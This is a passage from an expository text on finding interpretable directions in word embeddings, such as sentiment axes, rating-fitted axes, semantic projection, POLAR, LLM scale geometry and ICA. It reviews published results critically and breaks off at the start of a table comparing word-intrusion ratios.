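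### Predicting the sentiment of unseen words

Lexicon induction is the task of extending a list of labelled words to the rest of the vocabulary. Dufter and Schütze used it to compare Densifier, DensRay, a linear SVM and support vector regression (SVR). SVR fits numerical ratings and ignores errors below a set tolerance. They removed any overlap between training and test words, and scored the methods by Kendall's rank correlation, which is essentially the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

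| test | Densifier | DensRay | SVR | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment, Czech | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| sentiment, German | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.677 |
| sentiment, Spanish | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.571 | 0.576 |
| sentiment, French | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.555 | 0.565 |
| sentiment, English news | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
| sentiment, Twitter (trial set) | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.637 |
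| sentiment, Twitter (test set) | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.619 | 0.636 |
| concreteness, English | 0.599 | 0.602 | 0.655 | 0.641 |
| mean | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.613 | 0.618 |

Squaring the distances makes the method more reliable without hurting its performance. When Dufter and Schütze drew 40 random training sets of 512 or 2,048 words, Densifier's performance dropped sharply on at least one of them. The drop did not occur when they skipped the step that restores the rotation.

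The SVM beat both Densifier and DensRay in all eight tests. SVR did best on concreteness, where it could learn from the full range of human ratings, while the other methods used only whether a word was above or below the median. Splitting at the median makes the two groups about equal in size, so DensRay's 0.602 is roughly what the line joining the two groups' averages would score.

The correlations are also better than they look, because the correct answers in the first five tests are only "positive" or "negative", so many pairs of words are tied. Under the usual correction for ties, an axis that separated the two groups perfectly would score at most about 0.71. If Dufter and Schütze used that correction, the SVM's 0.677 on German is close to the maximum.

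The training lexicon can be small. Rothe and colleagues found that about 300 words were enough for good results on sentiment and concreteness. With 39 positive and 38 negative words, Densifier scored 0.627 on a Twitter test, compared with 0.654 when trained on several large lexicons.

Word frequency was harder to predict, with correlations of 0.36 in English and 0.46 in French. Rothe and colleagues suggest that embeddings contain little information about frequency, because rare words can appear in the same contexts as common ones. The test may also have contributed to the low correlations, because Densifier was trained to separate the 2,000 most frequent words from those ranked 20,000 to 22,000 but was tested on ordering words that were all among the top 5,000.

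### More than one direction will do

Rotating the embedding so that its first axis is the sentiment axis loses no information, because multiplying by the transposed rotation matrix recovers the original vectors exactly. Only discarding some of the new axes loses information. Rothe and colleagues tested the effect of keeping fewer axes on a neural network that classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Its accuracy was 66.6% with all 400 numbers per word, 66.2% with 40 and 64.6% with four, and training with four was 44 times faster. But the network also used scores from existing sentiment lexicons, so its accuracy did not depend on the vectors alone.

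A high score on unseen words shows that a linear rule can predict the property from the vectors, but not that the embedding has one true direction for it. All four methods in the table predict sentiment well, though they can produce different axes. Removing an axis from the vectors can also leave some of the property behind. In the slanted example, removing the SVM axis leaves only each word's position along (1, 1), which is proportional to the sum of its coordinates. The sums are 5 and −3 for the positive words, and 3 and −5 for the negative words, so a cut-off at 4 still classifies three of the four words correctly.

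Researchers who try to remove gender from embeddings face the same problem. *Null It Out* (2020) trains an SVM on GloVe vectors and removes the direction it finds, 35 times in all. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing a single direction, based on the group averages, hides gender from linear classifiers about as well. In the slanted example, removing (1, 0) is also enough, because it leaves both groups with the same values, 2 and −2. The number of directions that seem to carry a property therefore depends on the method used to find them. Removing the axis that predicts best, here the SVM's, may not hide the property.

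### Fitting the ratings themselves

Splitting words into two groups throws away differences of degree. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, fit an axis directly to numerical ratings. If people rate the danger of a dolphin at 2.1 and that of a tiger at 4.9, the projections of the two words should reflect that distance. For word vectors w with ratings y, the aim is to find an axis f that minimises

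the sum over words of (w·f − c·y − b)²

where c and b convert the ratings to the scale of the projections. As printed, the formula has a useless solution in which f, c and b are all zero. Fixing c at 1 rules this out and turns the problem into ordinary linear regression.

Most of the categories that Erk and Apidianaki study, such as animals and clothing, have about 50 rated words, and each word's GloVe vector has 300 numbers. Because there are more numbers than words, infinitely many axes normally fit the training ratings exactly, and this would be true even if the ratings were random. A close fit is therefore not evidence that an axis captures the property, so the axis has to be tested on how well it predicts the ratings of held-out words.

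Erk and Apidianaki narrow the choice by also using seed words, in this case opposites such as *safe* and *dangerous*. One version adds a penalty that grows as the axis turns away from the directions between the opposites. Another treats the seed words as extra data with extreme ratings. They report markedly better predictions than seed words gave alone, especially where the seed words had worked badly. On a size axis, for example, the ratings corrected estimates for *bee* and *ant* that had been too large.

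### Sixty-five ratings at once

This approach can be used for many properties. In *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) chose 65 features of experience that neuroscientists have linked to specialised processing in the brain, including *Colour*, *Pain*, *Music*, *Taste*, *Human* and *Fearful*. People recruited online rated how strongly they associated each feature with a word, from 0 to 6. For example, they rated the degree to which they think of a chair "as having a fixed location, as on a map" (quoted in *How the Brain Dynamically Constructs Sentence-Level Meanings From Word-Level Features*). The dataset covers 535 words, including 434 nouns. *Dog* averages 5.4 for *Vision* and 0.4 for *Cognition*, while *love* averages 0.8 for *Vision* and 4.5 for *Cognition*.

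*Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021) uses partial least squares regression to predict all 65 ratings from a word's vector. The regression first condenses the embedding into 30 coordinates that vary with the ratings as strongly as possible, then predicts every rating from those coordinates. Both steps are linear, so each rated feature still has its own axis in the original embedding.

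Chersoni and colleagues held out one word at a time, predicted its ratings and looked for the word whose actual ratings were most similar:

| embedding | correct word ranked first | correct word in top ten | mean correlation per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 18% | 58% | 0.69 |
| skip-gram with grammatical contexts | 23% | 74% | 0.77 |
| BERT, averaged over 1,000 sentences | 30% | 76% | 0.77 |
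| random vectors | 0% | 1% | −0.01 |

The last column gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across words, averaged over the features. Chersoni and colleagues also correlated the 65 predicted and actual ratings within each word, and by that measure even random vectors reached 0.20. This is probably because some features have high ratings for most words, so predicting the same average profile for every word gives a positive correlation. The per-feature correlation is a safer measure because predicting the same rating for every word doesn't raise it.

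The mapping predicted features related to thinking, causes and social life especially well. It did less well on features of space and time and on many sensory features. Chersoni and colleagues suggest that text is a good source for abstract meaning but a poor substitute for seeing and touching things. There were many exceptions, however. The mapping predicted some sensory features well, including *Colour*, *Shape*, *Motion*, *Loud* and *Music*, and it did much better on *Fast* than on *Slow*. BERT and the static embeddings had similar strengths and weaknesses.

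The predicted ratings can also help explain a classifier's mistakes. One classifier using fastText vectors failed to recognise *keen*, which can mean "to wail", as a verb for making a sound. The highest predicted ratings for *keen* included *Cognition*, *Social* and *Pleasant*, which fit the much more common adjective.

### Predicting the number of letters

Accurate predictions of ratings may be weak evidence of what the embedding contains. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, mapped BERT's static token vectors to the Binder features and got a rank correlation of 0.74. They then replaced every rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the feature, which is 2 for *dog* and *Taste*. Mapping the vectors to these meaningless numbers worked almost as well, with a correlation of 0.71.

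Herasimchyk and colleagues think this probably happened because differences in length produce many ties. Another reason could be that each feature name has a fixed length. *Communication*, at 13 letters, is much longer than most words. If the correlation compares the features within each word, a model could predict many of these large differences without using the word's vector.

A different test did separate the real ratings from the fake ones. Herasimchyk and colleagues checked how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours by actual ratings were also among its nearest neighbours by predicted ratings. The overlap was 56% for the real ratings, 30% for the differences in length and 19% for random numbers. They conclude that the mapping recovers which words are similar, but not the individual features that make them similar.

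That conclusion also matters for Chersoni and colleagues' results. Calculating a correlation for each feature avoids the problem of constant predictions, but features can occur together, like redness and roundness in the image example. An axis labelled *Face* could predict ratings well just by detecting living things. Words such as *statue* would make a better test, because a statue has a face but isn't alive.

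### From terror to praise

Researchers have recently used the 65 features to describe how words change in meaning. In *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) trained a mapping from BERT's contextual embeddings to the Binder ratings. A linear mapping, with its output squeezed into the range 0 to 6, made smaller errors than a neural network with four hidden layers. They then applied the linear mapping to each occurrence of a word in American texts from the 1910s and the 2000s, averaged the predicted ratings for each decade, and subtracted the earlier average from the later one.

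For *plane*, the predicted ratings for *Motion*, *Audition* and *Path* rose as the aircraft sense displaced the flat-surface sense. For *terrific*, the ratings for *Pleasant* and *Happy* rose while those for *Harm* and *Fearful* fell. *Terrific* had the largest positive shift among 8,570 words. *Explorer* lost some of its association with people because many of the later examples were about the web browser Internet Explorer.

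The mapping does little to improve measurements of how much a word has changed. On a standard test with 37 English words, its correlation with human judgements was 0.667, compared with 0.645 for the original BERT vectors. Its advantage is that it also describes the change, but the description depends on the 65 axes matching their labels in both periods, and the ratings used to learn those axes come from people living a century after the earlier texts.

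Oda and colleagues also report that about 75% of words shifted in a negative direction and only about half in a positive one. But they measured a negative shift by the largest change in seven features and a positive shift by the larger change in two. The largest of seven changes is more likely to be an increase than the larger of two, so more words would count as having become negative even if there were no trend.

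## Placing words on scales between opposites

Collecting ratings for dozens of features takes many volunteers, but a scale between two opposites needs little more than the opposites themselves, such as *cold* and *hot*. In the 1950s, long before word embeddings, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire on which people place a word between pairs of opposites. Someone might put *love* on one of seven spaces between *rivalry* and *friendship*, then do the same between *mind* and *heart*. A mark near one end shows a strong association with the word at that end, and a mark in the middle shows no clear association with either.

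Ratings on different scales overlap a great deal. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) recount in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* that ratings on many scales consistently reduced to about three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

A polar axis, which runs from one word to its opposite, is the embedding counterpart of Osgood's scale. Semantic projection scores a word on each axis separately, while the POLAR method computes its scores on all the axes together. The two methods can place the same word closer to opposite poles.

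### Dropping a word onto a line

Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are. A single cosine between *dolphin* and *alligator* cannot express both facts. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, therefore compare words on one property at a time. For size, they draw a line from *small* to *large* and drop each animal onto it at a right angle. If **a** is the vector of *large* minus the vector of *small*, the score of a word w is

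score(w) = w·**a** / |**a**|

Semantic projection uses three words for each pole (*large*, *big*, *huge* and *small*, *little*, *tiny*) and averages the nine possible differences between their vectors, so that the axis depends less on any one pair. This is the same as subtracting the average vector of the "small" words from that of the "large" words. DensRay finds the same axis when the two groups are equal in size and its two sums have equal weight, so semantic projection amounts to DensRay with six labelled words.

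Both poles are necessary because opposites appear in similar contexts. People describe soup, weather and baths as *hot* or *cold*, so the two vectors are similar. If *hot* is at (10, 1) and *cold* is at (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98, and a projection onto *hot* alone would mostly measure the first coordinate, which they share. Subtracting *cold* from *hot* gives (0, 2), which keeps only the coordinate on which they differ. When Grand and colleagues projected words onto one pole instead of the difference, the median correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.18 for the "more" pole (*large*) and to 0 for the "less" pole (*small*).

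*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that opposites are hard to tell from synonyms in language models too. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, the cosines of opposite pairs and synonym pairs differ modestly in the first table of token vectors and not at all in later layers. A scale can still be usable in such cases, because the invented vectors for *hot* and *cold* have almost the same direction but differ consistently on one coordinate.

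The nine lines for a property are only loosely aligned. The cosine between one line and the mean of the other eight averaged 0.53. Much of this alignment comes from shared words. For example, *large* − *small* and *large* − *tiny* both contain *large*. Six word vectors of equal length, all equally similar to one another, would give a cosine of 0.43 even though they have no size direction.

### The gender of names and the price of cities

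To test the method, Grand and colleagues chose nine categories of words, including animals, clothing, sports, cities and first names, most with 50 words. They combined each category with those of 17 properties that made sense for it. For each combination, 25 people rated every word on a slider from 0 to 100, with the three seed words for each pole printed at the ends. The researchers dropped four combinations on which people hardly agreed and compared the ratings for the remaining 52 with projections in a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding.

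The median correlation was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 combinations exceeded 0.5. In a typical combination, projection put 65% of word pairs in the same order as people did, where guessing would give 50%. On both measures together, 31 combinations were statistically significant. First names by gender had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Cities by cost had a correlation of −0.15 and professions by whether the work is indoors or outdoors had one of −0.12, so those two axes did not measure cost or work location.

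The combinations on which raters agreed more were only slightly easier to predict (a correlation of 0.22), so disagreement among raters explains little of this variation. The successes also extend beyond obvious cases such as whales and mice. Among the 31 significant combinations, removing the ten words with the most extreme ratings lowered the median correlation from 0.62 to 0.50, and agreement among the raters fell by a similar amount.

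Erk and Apidianaki tested their combination of seed words and ratings on the same data. Their measure is the share of word pairs in the right order:

| | seed words only | seed words and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| sports by speed | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| animals by intelligence | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| animals by danger | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| first names by gender | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| average | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The gain in the second column is smaller than it looks. With 50 words, Erk and Apidianaki fit the axis to 40 and test it on the other 10, and about 90% of the scored pairs combine a test word with a training word. An axis fitted to the ratings can reproduce the training words' ratings almost exactly. It would then order about three quarters of these mixed pairs correctly even if it gave every test word the average rating, because the average is usually on the correct side of a training word rated very high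 or very low. Its overall score would be above 0.7, while an uninformative seed axis would score 0.5.

The prediction errors support the same conclusion. The ratings are standardised, so always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of about 1. With BERT vectors, the combined method's error was 2.0, about twice that baseline, even though it put 71% of pairs in the right order. With GloVe, its error was 0.7, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than the rise from 0.64 to 0.80 suggests.

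### Solving for every scale at once

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, start from the same differences between opposites but use them another way. They look for coordinates e₁, e₂ and so on that rebuild the word's vector as a mixture of all N pair directions:

e₁**a**₁ + e₂**a**₂ + … + e_N**a**_N = w

If the pair directions are the rows of a matrix D, this is Dᵀe = w, and the solution is

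e = (Dᵀ)⁺ w

The plus sign stands for the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which can be used when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. If no mixture equals w exactly, it gives the closest one. If many mixtures equal w, it gives the one whose coordinates have the smallest sum of squares.

Take an embedding with two numbers per word, in which the direction from *cold* to *hot* is (1, 0) and the direction from *bland* to *spicy* is (1, 1). A word at (1, 0.5) has POLAR coordinates of 0.5 and 0.5, because half of each direction adds up to (1, 0.5). Now add a third pair, *chilly* to *warm*, that happens to have the same direction as *cold* to *hot*. The two temperature pairs must together contribute 0.5, and the smallest sum of squares comes from splitting it evenly:

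| | cold–hot | chilly–warm | bland–spicy |
|---|---|---|---|
| projection | 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| POLAR, two pairs | 0.5 | not used | 0.5 |
| POLAR, three pairs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The word's vector is unchanged, but its score for heat has halved. A property with many near-synonymous pairs can therefore rank lower among a word's top axes, because its score is split among those pairs. Real lists of opposites contain such pairs. For example, the five highest POLAR axes for *unlock* include both *foolish–intelligent* and *fool–smart*.

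The sign can change as well. A word at (1, 1.5) lies on the hot side of the temperature line, with a projection of 1, but its POLAR coordinates are −0.5 for *cold–hot* and 1.5 for *bland–spicy*. The spicy component already adds 1.5 units of heat, so the *cold–hot* coordinate has to be −0.5 to bring the total down to 1. It does not mean that the word is cold. Like a coefficient in a multiple regression, a POLAR coordinate gives the contribution of one pair when all the others are included, so its meaning depends on the other pairs on the list.

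### Trouble near 300 pairs

Mathew and colleagues used embeddings with 300 numbers per word. They found that the coordinates became unreliable when the number of pairs approached 300, and left that range out of their graphs.

To see why, suppose there are two dimensions and the only pair directions are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which almost coincide. The word at (1, 0.5) then needs coordinates of −49 and 50, because the pairs barely extend into the second dimension and reaching 0.5 takes a large multiple of each. If the word moves slightly, to (1, 0.51), the coordinates become −50 and 51. With only the first pair, the pseudo-inverse would leave out the second dimension and give a harmless coordinate of 1. With a third pair at (0, 1) added to the original two, all three coordinates would be about 0.5.

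The same thing happens in 300 dimensions. With far fewer than 300 pairs, the method can only approximate each word within the part of the space that the pairs cover. With far more than 300, many mixtures of the pairs match each word exactly, and the method returns one with small coordinates. With around 300, there are just enough pairs to match every word, so any direction that the pairs hardly cover produces enormous coordinates of opposite signs. Most tasks needed no more than about 400 pairs to do as well as the original vectors, and some needed fewer than 300.

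### High scores without the labels

The main experiments used 1,468 pairs of opposites from existing collections. Mathew and colleagues replaced the original vectors with the POLAR coordinates and repeated a range of standard tasks:

| | word2vec | word2vec, POLAR | GloVe | GloVe, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| news about Christianity or atheism | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
| type of question | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
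| sentiment of sentences | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| analogies | 0.740 | 0.704 | 0.751 | 0.727 |
| word similarity (SimLex-999) | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.374 | 0.455 |
| word relatedness (WS353-R) | 0.635 | 0.554 | 0.600 | 0.683 |

The last two rows are rank correlations with human judgements, and the others are shares of correct answers. Across all tasks, changes ranged from a fall of 12.8% (word2vec on relatedness) to a rise of 21.7% (GloVe on SimLex-999). Mathew and colleagues conclude that POLAR adds interpretability without much loss of performance.

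The performance is real, but it has almost nothing to do with the labels. If the 1,468 directions together span all 300 dimensions, computing Dᵀe recovers the original vector exactly. The new coordinates therefore contain the same information as the old ones, so a classifier trained on them can in principle learn the same rule. Shuffling the labels, so that *cold–hot* became *guilty–innocent*, would leave every number in the table unchanged. Differences between randomly chosen words would normally span all 300 dimensions too.

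The changes in word similarity come from the geometry. When the pairs cover the space, the dot product of two words' POLAR vectors is

e₁·e₂ = w₁ᵀ(DᵀD)⁻¹w₂

where e₁ and e₂ are now the full POLAR vectors of the two words. The matrix in the middle gives less weight to directions along which the opposites differ a lot, and more to the rest. With GloVe this reweighting improved seven of nine similarity tests, and with word2vec it worsened eight of the nine. Embeddings evidently differ in how much they gain from it.

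### Apple on the apple–orange scale

People have to judge whether the labels fit. For each of 100 randomly chosen words, Mathew and colleagues took the five axes with the largest POLAR scores in either direction and mixed them with five drawn from the half with scores closest to zero. Three annotators each chose the five axes that best characterised the word, and their votes determined a ranking.

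The annotators' top choice was among POLAR's top five 87.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their top two choices were both among POLAR's five 66.7% of the time, compared with 22% by chance. All five matched for only 8.6% of the words, still far above the 0.4% expected by chance.

The test is fairly easy because the alternatives come from axes on which the word scores close to zero, so an annotator only has to tell relevant axes from irrelevant ones. Using the axes ranked sixth to tenth as alternatives would have better tested the order of the scores. The annotators also never judged whether a word was placed toward the correct end of an axis. POLAR could have placed *Alaska* at the hot end of *cold–hot* and still received full credit, because temperature is relevant to Alaska.

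The annotators did not agree closely with each other. On average, they overlapped on 2.4 of their five choices, which Mathew and colleagues attribute to subjective judgement beyond the first two or three. They do not specify whether this is the overlap between two annotators or among all three. Two people choosing five of ten axes at random would share 2.5 on average, so 2.4 between two annotators would be no more agreement than chance. All three would share only 1.25 by chance, so 2.4 among all three would show some agreement. The good match between the votes and POLAR makes an overlap among all three more likely.

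Some of a word's top axes include the word itself. The highest axis for *apple* is *apple–orange*, the highest for *run* is *run–stop*, and *cool* scores highly on *cool–geek*. Under semantic projection, a word must lie on its own side of such a line, regardless of its meaning. If *apple* and *orange* have vectors of equal length, the projection of *apple* is half the distance between them. POLAR doesn't guarantee this, but a pair that includes the word is obviously useful for rebuilding the word's vector. Annotators will naturally choose *run–stop* for *run* too, so a fairer test would remove every pair that contains the word being judged.

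Other top axes are hard to justify. *Apple* also scores highly on *company–loneliness*, presumably because *company* can also mean a business. *Mobile–stationary* is among the top five axes for *phone*, *apple* and *unlock*, which relate more to mobile phones than to movement. This suggests that *mobile* is also being used in the wrong sense. For *unlock*, the annotators preferred *fee–freebie* and *power–weakness*, neither of which was in POLAR's top five.

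### One scale for each sense

*Right* is the opposite of both *left* and *wrong*, but a static embedding gives it the same vector on both scales. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using BERT's contextual embeddings. The researchers take 1,763 pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, each with example sentences. For the directional sense of *right*, they run sentences such as "A strange sound came from the right side" through BERT and average the vectors of *right*. They do the same for the opposite sense, subtract one average from the other, and apply a pseudo-inverse, as POLAR does.

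BERT's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so Engler and colleagues also subtract the average word's coordinates before interpreting a score. *Coal* and *snow* are far apart on a scale for *black* and *white* as colours, but both are close to neutral on a separate scale for *black* and *white* as terms for ethnicity.

Their first human test followed the design of the POLAR test but used only 15 words. This time the figures measure how often the method's top axes were among the five that the annotators favoured. The top axis was among them 87.6% of the time. Both of the top two were among them 55.8% of the time according to the published table, but about 65% according to the text. In a second test, people saw the ten highest axes for an ambiguous word and had to say which of two senses it had in the sentence. They were right about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.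 This tests more directly whether the axes are informative to a reader, although Engler and colleagues picked the examples by hand.

Neither test shows that the scores point to the correct pole, and at least one score points to the wrong one. *Doctor* scores strongly towards *guilty* on the scale from *innocent* to *guilty*. Engler and colleagues suggest that texts probably discuss guilty doctors more often than innocent ones because guilty doctors make better stories. If so, the axis measures which pole a word tends to appear with in texts, which differs from what most people believe about doctors.

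Performance on language tasks again changed little. The largest drop on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, was in rating how similar two sentences are, where the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.890 to 0.842. Converting BERT's 768-number vectors to positions on 1,763 scales can also preserve all the information in them, so these scores, like POLAR's, are little evidence of whether the labels are accurate.

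### Asking for the rating first

Large language models can now reproduce many of the human ratings that GloVe could not. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's LLaMA3-70B on the same 52 combinations of category and property. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.817, and the correlation exceeded 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations. It was lowest for clothing rated by age.

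Xu and colleagues used the model's internal state as it was about to rate an item, rather than a stored word vector. For each combination, they gave the model two examples with extreme values, such as an ant and a whale for the size of animals. They then had it rate every other animal and recorded its state just before it answered. Their scale was the state for the whale minus the state for the ant. The result shows that the model encodes how big animals are and that its state is organised along a line when it is about to give a rating, but not that a general size axis runs through its vocabulary, because the request for a size rating had already helped to shape the vectors. The examples also gave the model information that the GloVe projections lacked, although its advantage remained when Xu and colleagues left the extreme items out of the correlation.

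Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied the stored token vectors instead, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 models. They built 28 scales, each from ten pairs of opposites. They compared words' projections onto these scales with ratings from a recent repeat of a 1958 semantic differential study. For the repeat, 1,750 Americans rated words such as *army* and *tornado*. Across 301 words, the correlations between projections and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

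Those correlations aren't directly comparable with the GloVe results, because the word list mixes different kinds of things. An activity scale can do well by separating storms and children from furniture. Grand and colleagues' scales had to rank words of the same kind, such as sports.

### When kind also means good

The scales in these models overlap. Many pairs of axes in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model are nearly at right angles, but many others have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. People who find something *soft* also tend to find it *kind*, and the overlaps follow such associations. The cosines between axes correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey.

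Three components account for 40 to 55% of the variance in the words' scores on the 28 scales. Kozlowski and colleagues compare this with the 3.6% per component that they would expect if the scales were all at right angles. That baseline is probably too low, because word vectors vary more in some directions than in others, and scores on perpendicular scales can still be correlated.

In the 2026 study, Kozlowski and Boutyline avoided this problem by also analysing the axes themselves. They built 32 scales in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models. For 360 words, positions on these scales had correlations with human ratings that ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. Three components explained more than 45% of the variance among the axes in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and more than 33% in a 70-billion-parameter one. If the axes were perpendicular, three components would explain about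 9%. The first component closely matched the good–bad dimension in human ratings. The second and third did not individually match potency and activity well, but the three components together covered a similar space to the three human dimensions.

The overlaps also affect the models' answers. Kozlowski and colleagues moved the token vector of a word such as *winter* towards *beautiful* and asked the model whether it associated the word more with *kind* or *cruel*. The answer shifted towards *kind*. Across all pairs of scales, these side effects grew with the cosine between the axes. In the smallest Gemma model, moving a word along one axis shifted the answers on the most closely aligned scales by about 10 percentage points.

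This is expected from the geometry if the answers depend on a word's position along the second axis. A step of length s along one axis moves the word along the other by s times the cosine of the angle between them, so a step of 0.35 with a cosine of 0.3 also moves it 0.105 along the second scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern in the middle layers. The side effects were about ten times weaker in the large Llama model, but so were the intended effects, so its scales are not necessarily more independent. These experiments show that moving a word along a polar axis can change a model's output, which correlations with ratings cannot show.

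Whitening can reduce this overlap by rescaling the embedding so that the words spread out equally in every direction. When Kozlowski and colleagues did this, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that the overlap is part of the meaning, because people's judgements of kindness and beauty overlap too. POLAR rescales the space in a similar way, using the differences between opposites. The result therefore gives some reason to prefer simple projection to POLAR when the aim is to match human ratings, though the two kinds of rescaling are not identical.

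The overlap also makes a label harder to justify. Suppose people's ratings of kindness have a correlation of 0.8 with their ratings of goodness, and an axis labelled *kind–cruel* measures only goodness, with a correlation of 0.7 with the goodness ratings. If the axis's errors are unrelated to kindness, it will still have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with the kindness ratings, well within the range that Kozlowski and colleagues found. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the *kind–cruel* axis predicts kindness better than a *good–bad* axis does. The most useful test words are those that separate the two properties, as *statue* does for the *Face* axis. One example is *victory*, which most people would call good but not especially kind.

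## Finding axes without labels

An axis built from a word list, a set of ratings or a pair of opposites can only describe a property that someone chose beforehand. Other methods search an embedding for directions that stand out statistically, and a person then names each direction by looking at its top words. This avoids one kind of circularity, because the label isn't used to build the axis. However, the directions are chosen for their statistical pattern rather than their meaning, so some may have no sensible name.

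### Following the spread

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which word vectors differ most. It subtracts the average vector from every word vector, then finds the axis **a** of length 1 that maximises the variance of the scores w·**a**. Each later axis maximises the variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier axes.

A direction with large variance may not correspond to one concept. In a word2vec embedding that Yamagiwa and colleagues studied, the first few PCA axes reflected word frequency, and the others had no clear character.

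Whitening divides the scores on each PCA axis by their standard deviation. Every axis then has a variance of 1, and no two axes are correlated. The variance is now the same in every direction and stays the same under any rotation, so we can no longer use it to choose the axes. One option is ZCA whitening, which uses the rotation that keeps the words as close as possible to their original positions.

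Varimax instead looks for a rotation that gives each word a few large coordinates and many small ones. On whitened vectors, it comes down to minimising

the sum, over all words and all pairs of axes, of y_j² · y_k²

where y_j and y_k are a word's scores on the two axes. A word at (1, 1) adds 1 to this sum. If a rotation moves it to (1.41, 0), it adds nothing.

### Why bell curves are useless to ICA

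Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that an embedding is a mixture of statistically independent sources and tries to separate them. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, so a mixture is usually closer to normal than its sources. ICA therefore whitens the vectors and searches for the rotation that makes the scores on each axis as far from normal as possible.

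Suppose 10% of words have to do with cars and, independently, 10% have to do with Italy. Each group scores 3 on its own axis, and all other words score −0.33, which gives both axes a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Here is what happens on a third axis, halfway between them:

| words | share | car axis | Italian axis | halfway axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian cars | 1% | 3 | 3 | 4.24 |
| other car words | 9% | 3 | −0.33 | 1.89 |
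| other Italian words | 9% | −0.33 | 3 | 1.89 |
| everything else | 81% | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.47 |

The halfway axis also has a variance of 1, but it mixes *engine* and *pasta*. It can be distinguished from the other two axes by its kurtosis, which for standardised scores is the average fourth power minus 3. Kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and large when a few words have extreme scores. It is 5.11 on the car and Italian axes and 2.56 on the halfway axis, so a search for high kurtosis would find the two axes that make sense.

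If both sources were normally distributed, the kurtosis would be 0 at every angle. The whitened cloud would be perfectly round, and ICA could not identify the sources' axes. In word embeddings from the seven languages that Yamagiwa and colleagues examined, however, every ICA axis had positive kurtosis, with medians from 11.8 in Chinese to 30.1 in English. Their version of ICA measures non-normality with the average of log cosh(x) instead of kurtosis. Because log cosh(x) grows much more slowly than x⁴, a few extreme words affect this average less.

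Varimax is closely related to ICA. Rotation doesn't change a word vector's length, so making the products of its squared coordinates small also makes the sum of their fourth powers large. On whitened vectors, applying varimax is therefore almost the same as maximising the total kurtosis of the axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues present varimax only as a baseline, but its connection to ICA follows from the formula.

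### Ferrari = [cars] + [italian]

Yamagiwa and colleagues trained a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding on 17 million words of English and applied ICA to it. The top words on axis 26 included *cars*, *car* and *ferrari*, while those on axis 16 included *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles*. They named each axis after its top word, in square brackets. *Ferrari* scores high on [cars] and [italian], so they write

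ferrari = [cars] + [italian]

Similarly, *kurosawa* is [film] + [japanese] and *sushi* is [japanese] + [dishes].

The bracketed names are shorthand, because nobody has checked whether "cars" describes the axis better than "vehicles" or "motor racing". The equation is approximate, since *ferrari* has 298 other coordinates. The examples are also favourable, because Yamagiwa and colleagues picked words that score high on both axes in a pair. Some pairs, such as [dishes] and [cars], had no such words.

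They also measured how many axes are needed to capture similarity between words. They kept each word's largest coordinates, set the rest to zero and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings of word similarity. With all 300 coordinates, the average correlation over six tests was 0.45. With ten, it was 0.36 for ICA, 0.27 for varimax, 0.20 for PCA and 0.17 for ZCA. With only one, it was 0.20 for ICA. A word's ten largest ICA coordinates thus preserve most of the embedding's information about similarity, but the largest one or two do not.

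The top words on an axis don't always suggest a name for it. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) applies ICA to embeddings of whole texts and interprets each axis using the words with the most extreme values on it, out of 10,000 common words. The quality of these interpretations depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and on some datasets the words formed no clear category.

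### Measuring the intruder's distance

To compare the methods without human judges, Yamagiwa and colleagues used an automated version of the word intrusion test. With the top five words of each axis and one random intruder, they computed

ratio = average distance from the intruder to the top words / average distance between two top words

and averaged the ratio over all axes. A value of 1 means that the intruder is no farther from the top words than they are from each other.

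| method | what it looks for | ratio |
|---|---|---|
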